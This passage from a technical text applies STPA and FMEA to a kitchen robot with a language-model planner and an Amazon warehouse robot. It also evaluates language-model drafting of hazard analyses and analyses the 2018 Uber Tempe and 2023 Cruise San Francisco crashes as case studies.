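No UCA has the fourth type, which concerns duration, because each call is a single event and the skill ends by itself. Duration does matter one level down, where the hand-over program can open the gripper before the recipient has taken the weight, or keep pushing afterwards. The analyst lists both under the skill program. The analyst should always give a reason of this kind for an entry of "not applicable", so that a reviewer can challenge it.

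Each of the three errors in the scene description can lead to specific unsafe control actions. The "cold" pan can lead to HO-1 or P-1, the hidden hand to HO-3 or P-4, and the drain cleaner labelled "dish soap" to HO-2 or P-2.

### A warehouse robot at Amazon

In March 2026, Negri, who heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, presented an unfinished STPA of a warehouse robot at MIT's workshop on the method. The robot carries shelving pods and goods day and night among human workers, at up to 2 metres per second. It has no language planner. A neural network combines data from a laser scanner and a depth camera into a "world state", and a path planner and a motion controller act on it. An error in the world state can therefore lead to a dangerous movement, much as it can in the kitchen.

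The three losses are an injured or dead worker, damaged property and interrupted work. Negri lists three hazards: touching or coming too close to a person ("contact" in the table below), moving at speed near people ("speed"), and being in a restricted zone or unable to move ("zone"). The constraints include speed limits of 1.0 m/s within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 metre. The starting design can only drive normally or make an emergency stop, cannot detect unfamiliar input, and gives its operator only periodic logs.

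| UCA | Controller and command | How it is unsafe | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Motion controller: stop | Not given | Person within braking distance; gap in the world state or unfamiliar input | Contact |
| UCA-2 | Motion controller: stop | Too late | Person within braking distance; 150 ms delay from fleet overload | Contact |
| UCA-3 | Motion controller: stop | Too long | No person present; misclassified object | Zone |
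| UCA-4 | Motion controller: resume | Too soon | Person still 0.8 m away; perception confidence has recovered | Speed, then contact |
| UCA-5 | Motion controller: slow down | Not given | Person within 2 m; no rule tying speed to distance | Speed |
| UCA-6 | Motion controller: slow down | Wrong timing or order | Person within 2 m; speed falls only to 1.5 m/s | Speed |
| UCA-7 | Path planner: reroute | Not given | Path leads into a restricted zone; outdated map | Zone |
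| UCA-8 | Perception: update world state | Too late | Position estimate wrong by more than 0.2 m | Contact |
| UCA-9 | Perception: update world state | Given | Unfamiliar input; wrong labels with high confidence | Contact |

Several contexts mix the true state with a cause. For UCA-1, "person within braking distance" would be enough, since the robot should stop whatever caused the gap in its world state. UCA-5 has the same problem, because the missing speed rule explains why the robot fails to slow down. UCA-6 belongs under "given", because the command is the wrong size rather than at the wrong time.

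Negri then gives nine selected causal scenarios, most of which involve no broken part.

| Scenario | What happens | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| CS-1.1 | Another robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 ms as a person steps into the blind spot | UCA-1 |
| CS-1.2 | Staff wear yellow vests, which do not match the training data | UCA-1, UCA-9 |
| CS-1.3 | The scanner's signal weakens gradually and no alarm sounds | UCA-1, UCA-9 |
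| CS-1.4 | The lighting changes colour, and accuracy falls from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent over three months | UCA-1, UCA-9 |
| CS-2.1 | Fifty robots run on a system built for 20, and the delay grows from 22 to 180 ms | UCA-2 |
| CS-2.2 | Fifteen people and eight robots share a scene, and delays within specification add up to 116 ms | UCA-2 |
| CS-3.1 | Radio interference wipes out an emergency stop command, and the robot does not know it has missed one | UCA-7 |
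| CS-4.1 | Someone moves a stack of pallets, and the robot misjudges its own position | UCA-8 |
| CS-4.2 | A motion sensor drifts for four hours and comes to disagree with the scanner | UCA-8 |

Eight requirements complete the chain.

| Requirement | Content | UCAs addressed |
|---|---|---|
| SR-1 | Command a stop within 100 ms of detecting a person inside braking distance, in 95 per cent of cases, and never later than 150 ms | 1, 2 |
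| SR-2 | Detect at least 98 per cent of hazards across 50,000 scenarios | 1, 9 |
| SR-3 | On unfamiliar input, drift or degraded sensing, slow to 0.5 m/s within 2 seconds | 5, 6 |
| SR-4 | Keep detecting people when one type of sensor fails, in at least 99 per cent of such scenarios | 1, 9 |
| SR-5 | Make at least 95 per cent of safety interventions effective, with new hazards in under 2 per cent | 3, 4 |
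| SR-6 | Acknowledge safety commands within 10 ms, and resend them up to three times if no answer comes | 1, 2 |
| SR-7 | Keep the position error below 0.2 m, 99 per cent of the time | 8 |
| SR-8 | Show the operator live safety figures, and investigate a drop of over 5 per cent within 24 hours | 1 to 9 |

Negri derives a "runtime safety supervisor" from these requirements, a new controller between the human operator and the robot's navigation software. It has three parts. The first monitors for unfamiliar input, drift, delays and failing sensors. The second selects a graduated response, from a change of mode or speed to an emergency stop. The third predicts risks a short way ahead. Safety commands would travel over a link that confirms their arrival.

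The slides list all eight requirements as satisfied, but the figures are targets. When Negri presented them, the analysis and simulation were still in progress, and Amazon had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with ten robots or a six-month trial with 120. Negri says the starting design already meets SR-1 and SR-2 without the supervisor. This is hard to reconcile with scenarios in which the same design has delays of 180 ms and its accuracy falls to 91.7 per cent.

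### Following the links

Traceability means that a reader can follow each loss through hazards, UCAs and scenarios to a requirement, and back again. It helps an analyst find gaps without knowing anything about warehouses. The "leads to" column of Negri's scenarios includes UCA-1, 2, 7, 8 and 9, but not UCA-3, 4, 5 or 6. Negri shows only a selection of scenarios, so the full analysis may include some that lead to these four, but as presented, SR-3 and SR-5 address problems with no stated cause.

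Negri's summary matrix hides this gap because it groups the items by hazard. It puts UCA-5 and UCA-6 in the same row as CS-2.1 and CS-2.2, which lead to UCA-2 according to the scenario table. Readers could mistake a shared row for a causal link, so a matrix is safer with one UCA per row.

A traceability link can also be present but wrong. In CS-3.1, the operator gives the right stop command but the robot never receives it, yet the scenario points to UCA-7, the path planner's failure to reroute. STPA has a separate class of scenario for safe commands that get lost, and such a scenario should link directly to the contact hazard. SR-6, which would fix the radio link, addresses UCA-1 and UCA-2, so no UCA connects CS-3.1 to SR-6. They appear together only in the summary matrix, in the row for the zone hazard. UCA-8 and UCA-9 are also linked inconsistently, to the contact hazard in one table and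 to the zone hazard in the matrix.

Only SR-8 covers UCA-7, and it is a weak remedy. It requires live figures and an investigation within a day, which may prevent the next incident but will not turn back a robot that is about to enter a restricted zone.

The most important check compares the trigger of each requirement with the context of its UCA. UCA-1 applies when a person is within braking distance, but the clock in SR-1 starts when the robot *detects* a person, so someone hidden in the blind spot never starts it. SR-3 is meant to address UCA-5, in which the robot fails to slow down near a person, but only unfamiliar input or a degraded sensor triggers it. With familiar input and working sensors, the robot could pass a worker at full speed and still comply with SR-3. Both requirements depend on the robot's estimate of the situation rather than the true state that defines the UCA.

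*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) reports much larger gaps than these. The paper audits a government-funded, multi-year STPA of an important information system against SAE J3307, an STPA standard from March 2025. Of 70 items, 57 scored zero, meaning "not addressed", and none received full marks. Thomas and Young acknowledge that the standard appeared too late to guide much of the project. Still, the team used STPA's vocabulary without carrying out most of its activities. Its members were talented, but they had no experienced facilitator, formal training or implementation plan. For comparison, Thomas and Young cite a trained team that took about one to two weeks to analyse the aircraft flown by neural networks.

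### Drafting with language models

Working through every combination is tedious. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 UCAs and 320 loss scenarios. Language models write these entries in seconds, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes the models as effective at working through a checklist of ways a command can go wrong.

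Early results were poor. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), ChatGPT listed failures of a satellite's components as hazards, even though it had access to the STPA handbook and wrote that it had followed the guidance. In another 2024 evaluation, cited in Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* (2026), experts had to correct about half of the UCAs that ChatGPT-4 generated.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave the later GPT-4o much more information: a picture of the control structure for an aircraft's wheel brakes, the losses and hazards, and a few sample UCAs. Annotators judged 39 of its 50 UCAs correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. The wheel-brake example comes from the STPA handbook, so the answers may have been in the model's training data.

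The annotators may also have been lenient. They rated 49 of 50 loss scenarios correct and useful, including 22 tied to hazards left over from other examples. One of these hazards was a satellite failing to return scientific data, which has little to do with wheel brakes. GPT-4o generated one UCA in which the brake unit fails to engage automatic braking "when required", which is not a context, and linked it to the wrong hazard, aircraft flying too close together.

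Counting the good entries in a draft does not show how many are missing. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* addresses omissions by creating a slot for every combination of controller, command and UCA type. The model has to fill each slot with a UCA or a reason why none applies. Five models used the tool to analyse a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, and their averages ranged from 45 to 183 UCAs per system. The slots ensure that the model addresses each type, but it can still miss contexts. For example, the slot for "place, given" would look complete if it included the hot pan but not the drain cleaner. When one model's answers broke off in eight slots, the tool recorded those slots as "not applicable", with a note for the auditor. A reviewer who skipped them would miss any UCAs that belonged there.

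Human experts have yet to score that tool's output. In existing comparisons, the models do worse than experts. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, tried a structured workflow with document retrieval on a small manufacturing case in which people and machines work together. The workflow improved on an off-the-shelf model and saved experts' time, but found less than experts did on their own. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out whole analyses unaided. Neither applied systems thinking or followed up on its own earlier answers. Most of these evaluations used models several generations old, so a team would probably see lower error rates today.

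An AI's draft list of hazards influences the engineer who reads it, however good the model is. Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from such a list tends to look for the kinds of hazard already on it, spends most of the available time checking entries, and doubts any finding the AI did not share. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule. In Siddique's model these effects multiply. As an illustration, if the first three each left an engineer with 80 per cent of their usual ability to find new hazards, about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would remain. The paper is theoretical, but it draws on experiments about how people defer to automation. One way to avoid the first two effects is for engineers to finish their own analysis before they ask the AI to look for gaps.

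In the kitchen, the team would fill in the context tables first, then give them to a model with the control structure and ask it for missing variables and contexts. For each suggestion, someone has to check that the context is a true state and that the hazard follows from it. "Not applicable" entries need the same scrutiny. Some questions require a visit to the kitchen, such as whether the guard around the stand keeps hands away from a hot pan.

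## Tracing unsafe actions to wrong beliefs about the scene

The kitchen team's list of dangerous commands includes HO-1, "The planner calls 'hand over' when the object is hot enough to burn". In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst writes loss scenarios that explain why the planner might do this, and how someone might end up holding a hot pan even if the planner does not.

### Four ways to the same burn

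Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives a structured procedure for this step, which practitioners had found more ad hoc than listing unsafe control actions. The analyst divides the control loop into four parts and writes one broad scenario for each. Each scenario specifies the part's input and output, so the analyst only has to explain how that input could lead to that output.

| Part of the loop | Thomas's class | Broad scenario for HO-1 |
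|---|---|---|
| Controller | 1 | The scene description correctly shows that the pan is hot, and the planner calls "hand over" |
| Feedback path | 2 | The pan is hot, and the scene description does not adequately show it |
| Control path | 3 | The planner does not call "hand over", but the robot receives that command |
| Controlled process | 4 | The robot receives no such command, but the pan still ends up in someone's hand |

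For a language planner, it is useful to split the controller's part into two cases. In a misreading, the scene description is right but the planner's belief about the scene is wrong. In a bad decision, the belief is right but the planner still gives the dangerous command. Clearer wording in the scene description may fix a misreading but will not fix a bad decision. The other two cases are wrong feedback, which is Thomas's class 2, and faulty execution, which combines classes 3 and 4.

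Thomas recommends looking for solutions as soon as the broad scenarios exist. If the kitchen team decides that the robot will put every pan on the heat-proof stand instead of handing it over, the team no longer needs to work out, for HO-1, why perception misjudges a pan's temperature. If there is no such solution, the analyst refines the scenario by asking what could cause it, both when a part is broken and when every part is working. Thomas reports that on one project, engineers who knew the system answered such questions in under 15 minutes.

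Thomas lists trials of the procedure since 2016 in nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation, cars and software. All of them found scenarios that earlier work had missed, including catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. These are the developer's own reports, and an extra round of analysis with any method might also have found something new. Thomas acknowledges that the procedure takes longer to teach and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

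### The hot pan, from the camera to the skill call

A colleague took the pan off the hob two minutes ago, and its surface is at 150°C. An employee holds out a hand and tells the robot, "I'll take the pan." With wrong feedback, the burn comes about as follows:

1. The colour camera records a grey pan by the sink. At 150°C, the metal looks the same as at 20°C.
2. The perception network gives the state "cold" a score of 0.91.
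3. The software writes "pan, by the sink, cold, confidence 0.91" and adds this entry to the planner's prompt, the text that the language model receives.
4. The planner now believes that the pan is cold.
5. It calls "hand over" for the pan.
6. The skill program moves the pan to the employee's hand, and the employee takes hold of it.

To find causes that involve no broken part, Thomas reasons backwards from the sensor's output. If the Mars Polar Lander's touchdown sensors were working, they must have registered a vibration above their threshold, so the analyst asks what could shake the legs during the descent. The unfolding of the legs could, and so could the opening of the parachute. In the kitchen, the analyst assumes that perception is working and asks what could make a hot pan look like the cold pans in its training images. An empty pan gives off no steam, and once it is off the hob, nothing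 else in the picture indicates heat.

In a misreading, the planner starts from a correct entry but reaches a wrong belief. Suppose the software records the pan as "hot" because it was on a lit hob. The employee has just said, "That one's cooled down," about a different pan, and the planner wrongly concludes that this one is cool. Thomas stresses that a controller can receive a correct input and still act on another that conflicts with it.

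A bad decision occurs when the planner believes the pan is hot but prioritizes the employee's request, or assumes the employee is wearing oven gloves. The planner may also have no good alternative. If another pan is already on the stand, none of the robot's six skills can safely get rid of a hot pan.

For faulty execution, Thomas inverts the UCA, so that the planner does not call "hand over" for the hot pan but someone still gets burned. The planner may have called "hand over" earlier for a spatula, when nobody had a hand out. The call waits in a queue and runs when a hand appears. By then, the gripper is holding the pan. The burn can also happen without any "hand over" command. The robot pauses on its way to the stand to let a colleague pass, and the colleague sees the pan held out at waist height and takes it.

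Misreadings and bad decisions are hard to tell apart in a language model because it does not store its beliefs in a variable that engineers can inspect. Engineers can ask the planner to write down each object's state before it chooses a skill, but what it writes may differ from what determines its choice. They can also change only the pan's state in the scene description, from "hot" to "cold". If the planner chooses the same skill both times, the pan's state did not influence the choice. They can then ask it separately whether the hot pan would burn a bare hand. A correct answer suggests a bad decision and an incorrect one suggests a misreading, though this evidence is indirect. An analyst who cannot tell which occurred should still record the scenario.

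### How beliefs go wrong between perception and planner

The four types of UCA can also be used to ask how a belief went wrong. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, asks whether a belief stayed at its starting value, changed to a wrong one, changed too early or too late, or stopped changing too soon. Asking these questions about a scene description and a language planner suggests five mechanisms. These are deductions from how the link works and do not show how often each one occurs.

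The first is the loss of confidence values when software turns the scene into text. "The pan by the sink is cold" reads the same whether perception gave "cold" a score of 0.91 or 0.55. The difference matters because the planner should weigh the chance of a burn against the cost of caution. If *p* is the probability that the pan is hot, *B* the harm of a burn and *D* the cost of a detour to the stand, handing the pan over is only worthwhile when

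*p* × *B* < *D*, or *p* < *D*/*B*.

If a burn is 1,000 times as bad as a detour, *p* must be below 0.001. A score of 0.91 for "cold", taken as a probability, leaves 0.09 for "hot", which is 90 times the limit. Even the original entry was therefore too uncertain to justify a handover, and the planner cannot detect this without the score. Keeping the score in the text does not guarantee that the planner will use it. The score may also be ambiguous, because each entry makes several claims but has only one confidence value. For example, 0.91 could be the confidence that the object is a pan, while the confidence that it is cold could be much lower.

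A planner can also treat an object the camera hasn't seen as absent. The hand behind the cereal box has no entry in the list of objects, so a planner that takes the list as complete will conclude that the space is empty. Database designers use the term "closed-world assumption" for treating anything missing from the records as false. The assumption works for a list of employees, because the company knows whom it employs, but it fails here because a camera cannot see behind a box. Thomas's prompts include the general form of this error, in which a controller makes an assumption because feedback is unavailable.

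Old entries can stay in the prompt after the scene has changed. Suppose the software adds each new scene description below the previous ones. At 10:05 the pan was by the sink and cold. A colleague then used it and put it back while the robot's arm was blocking the camera, so the latest entry for the pan is still the one from 10:05, which lists it as cold. The timestamp helps only if the planner also has the current time and a rule for how long an entry remains valid. That period depends on the field, because an object's class rarely changes, a pan can heat up within minutes, and a hand can move in a fraction of a second.

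The planner can also connect a phrase to the wrong object. If a hot pan and a cold pan are both by the sink, "the pan by the sink" fits either one, and the planner may check the state of the cold pan and then call "hand over" for the hot one. The skill program can also choose the wrong pan after the planner has finished, for example if the planner calls "hand over" for "pan" and the program picks the nearest object of that class. In that case the planner's belief and decision were both right, and the cause belongs under faulty execution. Giving each object a unique identifier, carried from perception through to the skill call, prevents the skill program's error but not the planner's, because the planner still has to work out which identifier the employee meant.

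Finally, the planner may fill gaps with expectations learned from its training text, where pans by the sink usually need washing. If an entry has no state, the planner may treat the pan as cold, which in Thomas's terms is a default belief that no feedback has replaced. Expectations can also keep the planner from detecting a mistake. Perception mistook the drain cleaner for dish soap, perhaps partly because bottles beside a tap usually contain soap. A planner with the same expectation would not flag the entry.

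### Causes in the data and the training

The perception system may have labelled the pan "cold" because of how its training images were labelled. The annotators could not feel the pans, so they may have marked pans on a lit hob as hot and all others as cold. The network would then have learned to recognise lit hobs rather than hot pans. An analysis limited to the robot's operation would stop at "the network gives the wrong state" and miss this possible cause.

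Qi and colleagues' DeepSTPA method adds control loops for data preparation, training and evaluation, and for individual layers of the network. They tried it on a car's automatic emergency brake that uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The UCAs they found in development include an incomplete reward function, which may leave out secondary goals, and wrong training settings. Inside the network, they list a layer that examines the image too coarsely and passes on too little information.

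Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA's coverage of hazards and causes as comprehensive and ordinary STPA's as partial, but they also rate DeepSTPA as more complex and time-consuming. They assigned these verbal ratings themselves, comparing their work with another team's earlier analysis of an emergency brake. Some of their entries would also fail the usual test for an unsafe control action. For example, "Wrong hyperparameter setting" has no context, so a reviewer cannot tell which setting would be wrong or when. Their remedies, such as adding more varied training data, are similarly general.

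The kitchen team can use the development loops and still write complete UCAs:

- The labelling team marks a pan "cold" when nobody measured its temperature.
- The test team approves the network when the test images include no hot pans away from a hob.

Each of these leads directly to a constraint that someone can check. Analysing individual layers is less likely to help, because the team could not work out which pans the network will misjudge just from knowing that a layer loses detail.

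In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) analyse a controller that is a single network trained by reinforcement learning. Because the network has no separate parts to analyse, they divide its mission into subtasks instead of drawing its internal control structure. They then look for loss scenarios by disturbing the sensors, the motors or the surroundings and recording when the network fails, and they use the results to guide further training.

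Senczyszyn and colleagues use a simulated delivery drone in a forest as their example. With one tree in its way, the drone avoided it on every flight in calm air and in wind of 2.25 metres per second. The success rate fell to 95 per cent at 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. With three trees close together, it was 90 per cent in calm air. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, provided the obstacles resemble those in training.

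The evidence for that limit is weak. They flew 20 trials in the scenarios they describe in detail. If the 95 per cent success rate means 19 successes out of 20, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 22 per cent. Even in calm air, the drone flew closer to the tree than their safety constraint allowed. They added wind to the training, along with a penalty for flying too close, but do not report whether the drone improved. They also acknowledge that such tests show which conditions are associated with failure but do not explain the network's decisions.

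The same approach suits the kitchen robot's planner and takes less effort there because the input is text. Engineers can change one detail of the scene description at a time, run the planner and read the resulting skill call without moving the arm.

| Change to the scene description | Mechanism under test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the confidence in "cold" from 0.91 to 0.55 | Lost or unused confidence | The planner still calls "hand over" |
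| State that the cameras cannot see behind the cereal box | "Not seen" taken as "not there" | The planner still sends the gripper there |
| Make the pan's entry ten minutes old | Old entries | The planner still treats the pan as cold |
| Add a second pan with a different temperature | Phrase connected to the wrong object | The planner hands over the hot pan |
| Delete the pan's state | Expectations filling a gap | The planner treats the pan as cold |

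### Tempe, 2018: a label that kept changing

Two well-documented accidents show how the four cases apply to real events, beyond the invented kitchen example. Both involved self-driving cars without a language planner, so they test the division of causes but not the mechanisms that depend on text.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found no relevant mechanical defect, and the driving system had reported no sensor or system failure. The car's software assigned each object a class and used that class and the object's past movements to predict its path. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact.

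| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
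| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified the object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was walking across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software that planned the car's motion received this error as wrong feedback. If an analyst treats the whole driving system as one controller, the same error is a misreading, because the sensors had detected her and the system misinterpreted their data. The scenario is the same either way, but its name depends on where the analyst draws the controller's boundary.

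From 1.2 seconds before impact, the system correctly predicted a collision, but it responded badly because of a design decision. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed the car to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the danger or the human operator took over. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car would only sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. It therefore did not brake hard to reduce the severity of the impact, and it hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

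The operator was also a controller, and she wrongly believed the road was clear. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The car gave no alert when its one-second wait began, so its first warning came 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

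Volvo built the car with its own automatic emergency braking, but the system was designed to switch off in self-driving mode. Volvo later simulated the braking system with ideal sensors in 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

Uber later addressed the wrong feedback by changing its software to keep an object's history when the object's class changes. It also addressed the bad decision by having the software brake as hard as permitted even when a collision is unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

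The kitchen robot could lose information in the same way. Suppose its software has recorded that a pan was on a lit hob two minutes ago. A colleague then puts a lid on the pan, and perception now classes it as a "pot". The software creates a new entry with no record of the heat, although the object never left the camera's view.

### San Francisco, 2023: a collision in the wrong place

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) released a partly redacted analysis that it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

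Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable. It traced the second movement to a wrong belief about where the car had been hit. Just before the collision, the laser sensors that the collision detection system relied on detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. Using inaccurate tracking data, the system placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the system concluded that it still had to move.

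The car's tracking data and map were both wrong feedback. If the analyst again treats the whole driving system as the controller, there was also a misreading. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent found that the unstable classification did not contribute to the decision to pull over, because the car responded to every non-vehicle object as it would to a pedestrian. So, unlike in Tempe, a more stable label would not have helped.

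The rule for side impacts was arguably a bad decision in itself. Even if the car really had hit someone with its side, that person could have ended up underneath it. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. The rule treated the absence of a tracked person as evidence that the way was clear, which is the same mistake as assuming no hand is behind the cereal box.

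The car eventually stopped because of a mismatch in wheel speeds, not because it recognised a person. As it dragged the woman, one rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others, and the system treated this as a sign of a degraded condition and ordered an immediate stop.

Causes are easy to sort into the four cases once investigators have found them, so neither accident proves that the method would have predicted its causes. The accidents do show why an analyst should not stop at the first cause. In San Francisco, correcting the map would have removed one reason for the car to move but left in place a rule that could make the car drag someone on another street.

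The kitchen robot may need a similar rule for what to do after a collision. Suppose the gripper bumps into the colleague's hand behind the cereal box, and the software attributes the contact to the box because the hand has no entry. If the skill program then pulls the arm back along its path, it could drag the trapped hand along. The team's UCAs for "hand over" and "place" do not cover that movement, because the skill program starts it without a call from the planner. The team therefore has to return to the third step and analyse "retract the arm" as a command of the skill program.

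## Failure modes and effects analysis of the scene description

The kitchen team's loss scenarios start from a dangerous command and work back to the planner's representation of the scene. In an FMEA of the scene description, the team works forwards from each field that perception passes to the planner, asking how its content could be wrong, how that error could affect a command, and how the command could harm a person.

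The scene description is information rather than hardware, but FMEA has been applied to similar items before. NASA's software engineering handbook covers the failure modes of interfaces as well as parts. *Toward a Human-Centered Uml for Risk Analysis* adapts the FMEA worksheet to the messages that people and components exchange, and lists the ways each message can be wrong.

The team has to state what the scene description should deliver before listing its failure modes. For every object or person that matters to the next command, the description should give a true value in each field at the moment the planner uses it. Anything short of that is a failure mode, even if perception has met its own specification. The standard is strict because, as Molloy and McDermid point out in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (2022), decision-making software has to treat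 its model of the world as the truth. The software has no other source to check the model against.

### Guidewords for each field

A guideword is a short prompt, such as "no" or "late", that helps an analyst think of ways something could go wrong. The chemical industry developed guidewords for hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), which examine flows through pipework. SHARD, the method the MammoBot team used, adapts them to software but assumes fairly simple data, such as single numbers. Molloy and McDermid considered camera images too rich for SHARD. They reinterpreted the eleven original HAZOP guidewords for perception in self-driving cars, dropped "before" and "after", and added "intermittent".

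The kitchen team can reduce their list to nine failure modes that fit the six fields.

| Failure mode | Meaning in the scene description | Nearest guideword |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | An object or person has no entry, or a field is empty | No, less, part of |
| Invented | An entry describes something that is not there | More, as well as |
| Wrong class | The entry names the wrong kind of object | Other than |
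| Wrong state | The object is hot, full or open, and the entry gives another state | Other than |
| Wrong place | The position is off by more than the task can tolerate | More, less, other than |
| Wrong relation | "Beside", "on" or "behind" is false | Other than |
| Late | The entry was true earlier but no longer is | Late |
| Unstable | The entry keeps changing or vanishing while the object stays the same | Intermittent |
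| Overconfident | Entries with this confidence value are wrong more often than the value implies | None |

Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that the guide words "no", "less" and "part of" overlap, so the team loses little by merging them. Their list has no guide word for confidence, although they note that learned perception is often overconfident about inputs that were rare in its training data.

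Some guidewords suit only some fields. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) starts from the seven failure modes in the car industry's FMEA handbook: no function, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding and delayed. It applies them to a cruise control that reads speed limit signs and outputs a category (the limit) and a number (the distance to the sign). The distance can exceed the true value, but "degraded" and "exceeding" do not apply to the limit, which is either right or wrong. In the kitchen scene description, class, state and relations are categories. Position, confidence and timestamp are numbers, so the team has to decide how large an error in each counts as a failure.

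Campean and colleagues also add an "early" failure mode. For example, the kitchen software might record a pan as "on the stand" while the arm is still carrying it. The team can list this under "wrong relation", because the recorded relation is false when the planner reads it.

They analyse the sign's speed limit and distance separately, since either can be wrong without the other, but advise considering any correlation between the errors. Errors in the kitchen are likely to be correlated. For example, a network that mistakes a frying pan for a plate will probably also record it as cold.

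### Filling in the worksheet

The team needs fewer worksheet columns than the 1980 standard specifies. Two of them are for effects, one for the effect on the plan and one for the worst credible effect on people.

Suppose the robot already has four checks. Its software discards entries with a confidence below 0.8. The skill program checks each path against the listed objects. A sensor in the gripper detects whether it is holding something. The perception network passed an acceptance test on labelled images before delivery. The table gives the complete rows for the three errors that perception made on the same morning, with one error per column to save width. The ratings stay blank until the team agrees on scales.

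| Worksheet column | SD-1 | SD-2 | SD-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | State | Whole entry | Class |
| Failure mode | Wrong state: a hot pan appears as "cold" | Missing: a hand behind the cereal box has no entry | Wrong class: drain cleaner appears as "dish soap" |
| Effect on the plan | The planner hands the pan over or places it on the open shelf | The planner places a mug behind the box | The planner hands the bottle over as soap or leaves it by the sink |
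| Effect on people | Burned hand | Crushed or bruised hand | Chemical burns, or poisoning from badly rinsed dishes |
| Cause | Away from the hob, the pan shows no visible sign of heat; annotators labelled such pans "cold" without measuring them | The box blocks the camera's view, and the format has no field for unseen space | The label faces the wall, and most bottles beside a tap in the training images held soap |
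| Existing control | None effective: 0.91 passes the confidence rule, and the acceptance test had no hot pans away from a hob | None effective: the path check covers only listed objects | None effective: 0.88 passes the confidence rule, and the acceptance test showed chemicals only with their labels visible |
| Severity | | | |
| Occurrence | | | |
| Detection | | | |
| Related UCAs | HO-1, P-1, P-6, P-7 | HO-3, P-4 | HO-2, P-2 |

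The entry "None effective" is more useful than a list of the robot's checks, because a reader could assume that a listed check catches the error in that row.

The next table covers the other six failure modes. It leaves out the rating columns because they would also be blank at this stage.

| Row | Failure mode | Effect on the plan | Effect on people | Cause | Existing control | Related UCAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
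| SD-4 | Invented: a rubber glove on the tap appears as a hand | The planner hands a glass to nobody | Cuts from broken glass | Few gloves in the training images | None effective | HO-6 |
| SD-5 | Wrong place: the heat-proof stand appears 10 cm too far left | None: "place" on the stand is correct, but the arm sets a hot pan half over the edge | Burns from the falling pan | Someone knocked the camera out of alignment | None effective: the path check uses the same position | None |
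| SD-6 | Wrong relation: a tea towel on the stand appears as "beside the stand" | The planner places a hot pan on the towel | Burns or smoke inhalation from a fire | The towel lies flat, and the camera sees the stand from the side | None | P-8 |
| SD-7 | Late: a hand still appears as held out after its owner has withdrawn it | The planner hands over a heavy pot | Injured foot | The computer is overloaded and updates arrive late | None: nothing checks the timestamp | HO-6 |
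| SD-8 | Unstable: the entry for a half-hidden hand comes and goes | The planner calls "place" during a gap | Crushed or bruised hand | The detection score fluctuates around 0.8 | None effective: the path check uses only the latest update | HO-3, P-4 |
| SD-9 | Overconfident: of the entries with a confidence of 0.9, only seven in ten are right | The planner acts on entries it should have questioned | Depends on which value is wrong | Nobody compared the scores with actual results | Confidence rule, which this error defeats | All those that depend on class or state |

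Unlike the other rows, SD-9 cannot be recognised from a single entry, because a confidence of 0.9 allows for one error in ten. Overconfidence causes harm only indirectly, by weakening a control that other rows rely on. Too little confidence can also be harmful. If perception gives a clearly visible hand a score of 0.7, the software's check for doubtful information discards the entry, and the hand is missing from the scene description.

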